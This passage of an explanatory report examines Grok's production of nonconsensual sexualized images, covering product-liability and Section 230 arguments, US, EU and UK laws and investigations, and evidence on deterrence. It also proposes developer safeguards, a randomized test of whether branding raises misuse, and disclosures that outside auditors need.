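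Some of Baltimore's evidence is poor. The city says the companies promised that Spicy Mode "does not support uploading photos of real people", but its footnote cites a website outside xAI's domain. If neither xAI nor X published that page, the promise wasn't theirs. The city also says in one place that the *New York Times* estimate of 1.8 million images included men and children, although the newspaper counted only women. It estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents had X accounts and treats them all as exposed to Grok's images or at risk of appearing in one, but having an account doesn't show that someone saw an abusive image or read X's rules.

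These errors make the harm harder to estimate, but they don't defeat the claim, because X's published rules and Yaccarino's testimony are much better sources.

### Can a playful feature be a defect?

*Lemmon v. Snap* is the closest case involving a playful feature. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed on a photo or video. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording 100 miles an hour or more, and that its maker, Snap, knew or should have known that the filter encouraged speeding.

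A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it in 2021. It held that the parents were suing Snap over its duty to design a reasonably safe product. The court didn't decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash, so the case shows only that such a claim can go ahead.

The people killed in *Lemmon* were in the car where the filter was allegedly used. A fake nude usually harms someone other than the tool's user, so *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a Georgia case, is a better match. A driver allegedly using the same filter had crashed into another man's car. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer's duty of careful design can cover foreseeable misuse by a customer, even when the misuse injures a third person.

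Misuse of Grok was easy to foresee by the end of 2025. In August, consumer groups had asked for an investigation of its "spicy" setting (Consumer Federation of America, *Spicy Grok Request for Investigation Consumer Coalition*, 2025). Vergnolle cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of that year. Safer designs were also available, since other companies' tools refused the kind of request that Grok carried out.

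The type of injury is a bigger obstacle, because product liability law developed around physical injury and property damage, and the harm from a fake nude is mostly humiliation, fear and loss of privacy. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product. Baltimore avoids some of these problems by also claiming that the companies' practices are unfair, arguing that people can't reasonably avoid harm from a tool that may edit their photos without their knowledge.

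The evidence on persona and framing bears on causation. A plaintiff who blames the playful style must show that it led to the harm, and the company can answer that the same user would have made the image anyway. The devil survey and the dial experiment make the plaintiff's claim plausible, but they can't show what a particular user would have done without that style. A plaintiff who blames a missing filter has an easier task, because a working filter would have blocked the request whatever the user's motives. The user might still have gone to another tool, but Grok would not have made the image.

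Some victims may have no case against a tool's branding. Barmann mentions a class action that three Tennessee teenagers filed in March, alleging that people used third-party apps running on Grok to make sexualized deepfakes of them. People using such an app might not know it runs on Grok, so the model's safeguards would be a more relevant target for a lawsuit than its "spicy" marketing.

### Is the picture the user's content?

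US internet companies often defend themselves with Section 230, a 1996 provision that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user uploads a fake nude made elsewhere, X can usually rely on Section 230. Whether the provision also covers an image made by X's own chatbot is disputed.

The statute withholds protection from anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. A company can argue that the user supplied the photo and the instruction, so the chatbot is no more the author than a photo editor would be. Baltimore argues that Grok "functions as the creator" because the model determines what the final picture looks like. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a nonbinding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that material generated by AI would fall outside the protection.

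A preset mode strengthens the case for holding the developer responsible. If a user writes a paragraph describing how a colleague should look undressed, the company can say that the idea was the user's. If he instead presses "Spicy" and the tool adds nudity he never mentioned, as happened in The Verge's test, much of the idea came from the tool. That makes it easier for the user to deny responsibility and harder for the developer.

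Plaintiffs bring claims about deception and design partly to get around Section 230. A company's promises are its own words, and in *Lemmon* the speed filter was Snap's own feature. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap because the parents' claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted. A claim that X should have removed Grok's images faster would be more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, since it comes closer to treating X as a publisher.

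### What do the current rules require?

Newer laws in the US, the EU and the UK cover sexual deepfakes or the platforms that host them, so regulators don't have to apply old cases about file sharing or speeding to Grok. The laws differ in whether they put the duty on the person who posts an image, the platform that hosts it or the company that supplies the tool.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main requirement | In force from |
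|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who post | Don't publish NCII, including AI-made images | May 2025 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms | Remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce the risks the service creates | August 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Don't offer or use tools that make NCII | December 2, 2026 |
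| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms | Assess and reduce exposure to illegal content | March 2025 |
| UK criminal law | Individuals | Don't share (2024) or make (2026) sexual deepfakes without consent | 2024 and 2026 |

The US act covers publication and removal, so it does little about a private tool that makes a fake nude and shows it only to the user. The EU's new ban applies at that earlier stage, and it took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers can't put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such material. Breaking the ban can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

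The AI Act ban applies regardless of a tool's name. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers systems that make realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities" without that person's explicit consent. A face-swap app with a Disney-style icon can therefore fall under the ban as easily as a site with a cruder name. That is sensible, because many of the apps with innocent store descriptions completed nude swaps.

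The same wording may leave out much of what happened on X, because a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini doesn't show intimate parts. In the spring data from Fontana and colleagues, 54% of the confirmed cases involved putting the person in a sexualized outfit, and 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. Some cases involved both, so these figures don't show how many would fall outside the ban. The Commission may clarify the limits in its guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

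The UK government has proposed a ban that would depend more on presentation. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told Parliament that the government would make it illegal to supply tools designed to create NCII. Advertising is good evidence of what a tool is designed for, so a ban worded that way would clearly cover a site that promises to undress women. It might not cover a general image editor with no filters, which is roughly what Grok was.

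### The investigations of X

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act. On December 3, Vergnolle described the outcome as still pending. The act requires very large platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks they create. X has published three, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

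X might argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between the two and concluded that each of Grok's three versions is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed all of them. If the Commission accepts that, a platform couldn't avoid responsibility for a chatbot by running it under another name and through another company. The complaint would be that X failed to look for the risk, so the Commission wouldn't need to show that Grok's persona had caused any of the harm.

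These cases are slow. The European Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on scam advertisements more than two and a half years later (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of its worldwide turnover.

In late 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under this law, partly because anyone could buy the blue checkmark that users took as a sign of a verified account. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July. That case is separate from the one about Grok, but it shows that European regulators will penalize a misleading label without proof that it led to a particular crime.

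The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026, under the Online Safety Act, which lets it fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In February, with that investigation still open, Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service because of how the act applies to chatbots. A duty that covers only platforms can leave out the same chatbot when people use it in private.

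### Punish users or regulate tools?

SpaceXSI's answer to the states was to prosecute the users, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act began that way, by making publication a crime. The best evidence on whether this deters people comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, whose study of three forums after the act passed the House found rising activity. Compared with what their model predicted, the increases were substantial:

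| Where | Extra posts per week |
|---|---|
| 4chan's board for adult requests | 3,294 |
| Section for fakes on the second site | 737 |
| "AI-generated" category on the third site | 103 |

The 4chan figure is the least certain because the site had been offline for 11 days just before the vote and the researchers had only nine other boards to compare it with. Of 1,000 opening posts they sampled on that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone, often a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. Two other categories on the third site, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no clear change.

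The law may have deterred some people while the closure of MrDeepfakes sent others to these forums, but the closure is unlikely to account for the whole rise. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over its seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The second site alone gained more than five times that. This is only a rough check, because MrDeepfakes was probably busier than average near the end.

The study's data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to start removing images, so it tested the threat of punishment but not the removal duty. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals during their study, and the second site seems to ignore requests to take images down. That site's records point to Belize, which puts it largely out of reach of American regulators.

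Some people on these forums keep up with the law, but it doesn't deter them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who compared the American and British rules in August 2025 and decided that AI pornography of celebrities was "still legal" in the UK. He was wrong about sharing it, which had been a crime there since January 2024. An anonymous user has little reason to check, since the police would first have to identify him.

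A rule for developers doesn't require anyone to identify the user, because it changes how often the tool complies with requests. X's restrictions in January are the closest example, and the share of revealing images fell sharply around that time. Even the prospect of a law can lead a company with something to lose to change its policies. Civitai, a large site for sharing AI image models, did so in April 2025 in anticipation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

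Companies with less to lose may just ignore the rule. The day after the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but operators who hide their identities and take cryptocurrency may be as hard to punish as their customers.

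*It Takes a Forum* therefore argues for stricter rules on the businesses these operators depend on, such as payment processors, file-sharing services and sites that host AI models. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are less hopeful, because earlier attempts to cut off payments often led sites to switch to cryptocurrency or other providers. *It Takes a Forum* also warns that broad rules could burden people who have done nothing wrong, and gives online age checks as an example.

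## What should developers do, given this evidence?

Laws like the EU's new ban mostly limit what a tool may produce and leave its name, persona and defaults to the developer. Developers have good reason to change defaults and labels that make abuse easy, because such changes usually have few downsides. They have much weaker reason to give up a cheeky persona.

### Why presentation might carry a duty

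The argument that developers have a duty to act begins with how predictable the misuse was. Ding and colleagues describe advocates warning of a "predictable proliferation" of fake intimate images as companies add "spicy" and "erotica" modes to their chatbots. RAINN gave such a warning about Grok's "Spicy" preset, though the surge of these images on X came through public photo editing instead. Critics correctly predicted that people would misuse Grok, but that is different from predicting that its presentation would cause the misuse. The first prediction is enough to support a duty to install safeguards, but a duty to choose a tamer name requires both.

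Most of the harm also falls on people who, unlike a company's customers, never signed up for the tool and can't protect themselves by not using it. About 23% of the people targeted in the Grok cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed were private individuals. The AI model that sorted the targets got their public role right only 52% of the time, but the researchers think the true share of private individuals is, if anything, higher. Ding and colleagues cite a worldwide count of nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected by AI-generated intimate images, and mention schools in Australia and South Korea that let students remove their photos from the yearbook.

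Finally, changing a label costs little, so it can be worthwhile even if it prevents only a little harm. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a mischievous name raises attempts by 17%, as in the largest devil experiment, and otherwise has no effect. For a tool that makes 1,000 abusive images a month, a plainer name would then prevent about 29 of them on average. That seems enough to justify changing the name, though it wouldn't justify an expensive measure.

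The drawbacks of a tamer persona aren't always small, however. Former employees said xAI embraced sexual material to attract users, so a tamer Grok might lose some. Developers needn't regret losing customers who wanted to make fake nude images of their colleagues, but people who just liked the rude jokes would lose something too.

### What can developers say in reply?

One answer is that users are responsible for what they ask for, and xAI has acted on this view. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. Masnick and Bode note on the technology site Techdirt that police have arrested people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X.

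The man who asked for the images can be fully responsible for asking, and the company can still be at fault for making them. Masnick argues that Musk's own bikini picture drew a lot of attention to what Grok would do in public, and Musk's later warning about consequences didn't undo that.

Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) offer a better reply in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, where they write that it can't be a designer's responsibility to "curb all potentially-harmful usage". This is a good answer to anyone who blames a toolmaker for every crime committed with the tool. It works less well against a duty over how the tool is presented, because a developer can review the wording of its own interface even though it can't anticipate every request.

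Adults are also free to make crude or sexual work, and some of the complaints Novak obtained came from Grok customers who wanted fewer limits. A developer could offer them the same material under a dull label such as "adult content, invented people only". They would lose only the rude tone, but some people like a rude chatbot for its own sake. Asking a developer to drop a persona should therefore require more evidence than asking for a clearer label.

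Stricter tools also refuse more harmless requests. If a filter wrongly refused 5% of them, then at the abuse rate in the spring Grok data it would turn away nearly five harmless conversations for every three abusive ones it could catch. This is a serious objection to crude filters, but not to plainer names, because changing a name doesn't block any requests. Anyone worried about over-refusal therefore has reason to find out whether changes in presentation reduce misuse.

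The hardest objection to answer is the lack of direct evidence that presentation affects misuse. The experiments measured confessions, contributions in games and lies worth a few cents, so a tamer name might do nothing. It could even do harm if a company renamed its tool instead of fixing the filters, since some of the worst face-swap apps had innocent names. These are good reasons to put safeguards first, but they don't justify companies ignoring presentation indefinitely, because only they have the users and logs to test whether it matters.

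### Which measures affect which rate?

Each proposed measure acts mainly on attempts, compliance or sharing, and the support for them varies a great deal.

| Measure | Mainly affects | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer name or persona | Attempts | Experimental, but from surveys and games |
| Fewer vague presets, blunter labels | Attempts | Experimental, but from cheating for small sums |
| Warnings and pauses | Attempts | Experimental, but from searches and posts |
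| Blocking sexualized edits of real people | Compliance | Observational, from Grok in January |
| Filters that read the whole conversation | Compliance | Reasoned from the requests people make |
| Private output by default | Sharing | Reasoned only |
| A setting that blocks edits of one's photos | Sharing | Reasoned only |

The reasoning behind filters that check the whole conversation is strong. In about 75% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, users combined two or more kinds of edit, and in 28% they asked for a specific costume, so the latest instruction alone may look harmless. The researchers therefore want platforms to check the pictures, the request, the earlier conversation and the result together before posting anything.

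Such a filter would have drawbacks. The company would have to analyze more of what people write, and with more context, the filter might also flag more innocent messages. It would also need regular testing after release. In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* that users could still get fake nudes from Grok, although xAI claimed to have dealt with the misuse.

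Some measures give the person in the photo some control. X has added a switch to block Grok's edits, as the DC Attorney General and 34 others had demanded. But according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*, it only stops people from tagging Grok in a reply to the photo. Someone can still save the picture and edit it another way, so the switch does little to prevent fakes, though it does keep Grok from posting one directly under the victim's own photo.

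It also protects only people who know about it and turn it on. Meta made a similar choice in July 2026, when it automatically opted all public Instagram accounts into its Muse Image AI (Dent, 2026, *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures*). Sora's original opt-in rule is better suited to protecting people who have never heard of the tool, though it also blocks harmless edits of a friend who would have said yes.

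A company that makes output private by default should track attempts as well as public images, because attempts could rise while public images fall.

### What does published guidance ask for?

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, promotes Safety by Design, which means building protections into a product before release. Its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, warned in *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* that harms "will only get worse" if companies don't build in guardrails from the outset. A statement carried by Medianet applies the same approach to Grok and says eSafety expects services to proactively minimize unlawful material and material harmful to children.

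Weisz and colleagues at IBM developed more detailed principles for designers and tried them with two teams building generative AI products. They advise designers to decide whether to show or restrict abilities beyond a product's intended use, which applies to a preset that adds nudity nobody requested. They also advise designers to test and monitor for "user harms", and to balance the values of people who create, adopt or use a system. Both of these leave out the person in the photo, who usually isn't the user. Developers of image editors need a broader rule that covers anyone the tool can depict.

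The US child-protection nonprofit Thorn helped write principles for preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the companies that signed them agreed to publish their progress. The nine commitments in the principles cover areas such as training data, testing, safeguards and model hosting, but none covers a tool's name, tone or presets. Thorn's review of the first year, *Safety by Design* (2025), comes closest by including chatbots with adult personas that engage sexually with children in its list of abusive tools that search engines should stop showing.

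Eleven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic but not xAI, reported on their progress in *Safety by Design*, Thorn's annual report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025). The product safeguards they described were mostly filters, warnings, bans and ways to report abuse. OpenAI said it restricted edits to images of minors. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said its filter took a user's earlier prompts into account, which is a step toward screening the whole conversation. Civitai had not yet given accuracy figures for that filter, but it said its models that scan finished images were 75% to 80% accurate.

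Mistral AI did not yet have a way to detect sexual images of children generated by the models on its cloud service. All of this describes the year to April 2025, so the companies may have changed their practices since.

### A test that a company could run

A company with a popular image editor could test directly whether presentation raises attempts at misuse. It would give new users the same tool with the same filters, but randomly assign half of them to see a mischievous name and half a plain one. The filters would block all harmful output, and researchers would count only what people asked for. A second test could vary a preset instead of the name.

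The researchers should count people who make at least one harmful request, rather than the requests themselves, because a few very active users can skew a count of requests. If a company had randomly split the users in the Grok data into two groups, there would have been about an even chance of six or more of the nine most active users landing in the same group. A six-to-three split alone would have given one group about 14% more cases than the other, even if the name had no effect.

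Counting people also keeps blocking from distorting the result much, because a user's first harmful request comes before the tool has refused any of their harmful requests. Counting every request would also pick up differences in how persistently people try again after a refusal.

Suppose 3% of users make a harmful request with the plain name, and the company wants to detect a rise to 4%. That is a realistic scale, since 4.2% of the people who asked Grok for images in the spring study had at least one confirmed case. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

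n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The numbers work out as follows:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0675
- (0.04 − 0.03)² = 0.0001
- n = 7.84 × 0.0675 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,292

The test therefore needs about 5,300 users per group, or 10,600 in total. The Agnes AI persona experiment had 9,586, so a test of this size is clearly practical. The number depends heavily on how common misuse is and how large an effect the company wants to detect:

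| Plain name | Mischievous name | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | about 750 |
| 3% | 4% | about 5,300 |
| 3% | 3.5% | about 19,700 |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | about 54,700 |

The ratio in the third row is close to the 1.17 found in the largest devil experiment. A test with 5,300 users per group would probably miss an effect that small, so a company shouldn't treat a null result as proof that its branding is harmless.

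Researchers would need to define a harmful request in advance. The judges should count veiled requests as harmful and shouldn't know which version each person saw. For an ambiguous preset like "Spicy", researchers could report two counts, one of every use of the preset on a stranger's photo and one of only the requests where the user also typed something harmful.

### Is it ethical to tempt people?

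If the mischievous name really raised the rate from 3% to 4%, about 53 people in that group would make a harmful request that they wouldn't otherwise have made. The tool would refuse them, but some might then try another tool. The company would have given them the idea, and a stranger could be harmed as a result.

Blocking might also fail. In the example, about 370 people would make a harmful request. If each tried three times and the filter missed 1.6% of attempts, as Sora's did in OpenAI's tests of sexual videos using a person's likeness, about 18 abusive results would get through. The company should therefore hold back any edited picture of a real person until it passes a second check.

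Consent is difficult too, because telling users that a study is counting harmful requests would change what they ask for, as the devil experiments on privacy suggest. The Australian warning trials studied people who didn't know about the research. An independent ethics board could allow a study without prior consent if the company told users afterwards and removed their names from the data. The people in the uploaded photos wouldn't have consented either, so the researchers should analyze the requests and delete the photos quickly.

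A company that already has a provocative preset could avoid much of the problem by removing it for a random half of its users. This would give nearly the same comparison without exposing anyone to more temptation than before. The company could also end the test early if the difference became clear. The main disadvantage is that existing users know the old version, so the results might not apply to people who have never seen it.

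### What would the test miss?

Random assignment removes selection effects, but a company also needs to know how large they are. A test that recruits people through a neutral advertisement can't show whom the mischievous brand would have attracted. In the earlier hypothetical example, where the brand doubled the misuse rate only by attracting different people, this test would find no effect.

A second round of random assignment could separate the two effects. The company would randomly show people either a mischievous or a plain advertisement, then randomly give those who signed up one of the two versions of the tool. Differences between people who saw different advertisements but got the same version would mostly reflect selection, while differences between people who saw the same advertisement but got different versions would reflect the tool's effect on behavior. This would need more people,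 because few who see an advertisement sign up.

Neither version of the test would capture a trend like the one on X, where people copied requests they had seen others make. An ethical test has to block the output, which prevents that kind of imitation. The test would therefore estimate how presentation affects individuals, and the effect on a crowd could be much larger.

### What do outside auditors need?

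Companies could run such tests and publish only the flattering results, so outsiders need enough information to check the tests. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* found that 38% of major technology companies published ethical principles for AI, but none disclosed the results of their human rights impact assessments.

The Thorn report also gives counts of detected misuse, but they don't show rates of misuse because they come without the total number of prompts. Civitai detected 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on sexual exploitation of children, and Invoke, another image-generation company, detected 3,302. Civitai's count may be about a hundred times higher because it had far more users or a more sensitive filter.

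Some of the figures are also puzzling. Civitai said it had displayed 1,691,460 warnings, which is exactly five times its number of prohibited prompts. Two separate counts would almost never be exact multiples, so one may be an estimate based on the other. Thorn says it did not audit any of the companies' data.

A useful disclosure would include the total number of requests, how many asked for something harmful (including those refused), how many of those the tool carried out, and how many of the results were shared. Anyone could then calculate the attempt, compliance and sharing rates. The disclosure should also include the number of people who made the harmful requests and the company's definition of harm. Auditors would need separate figures for each preset and the dates of any changes to names, defaults or filters, so that they don't attribute the effect of a new filter to a new name.

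Auditors also need a random sample of the requests the company's filter did not flag. Invoke reported that it hadn't yet identified a case its filter had missed, but a company can find such cases only by looking beyond what the filter catches. If auditors read 3,000 random unflagged requests and found no abuse, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand unflagged requests were abusive. On a tool with a million requests a day, the filter could still be missing up to about 1,000 abusive requests daily.

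Outsiders can't get this information on their own. After X refused their request for data, Fontana and colleagues used a method they acknowledge probably broke X's rules, and it still reached only public conversations. Regulators can demand more. The statement carried by Medianet says X had already received notices requiring it to report how it handles child sexual exploitation, including on Grok.

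Testing for child abuse material is also difficult because the law restricts who may handle it, even for research. Thorn considers independent evaluation important and wants governments and companies to form partnerships that would let outsiders test lawfully. It also led the creation of a working group at the standards body IEEE, which voted in September 2025 to send a draft standard on child safety in generative AI to ballot. For adult images, auditors can already test a tool without using a real victim, as Daffalla and colleagues did when they tested face-swap apps on AI-generated people.
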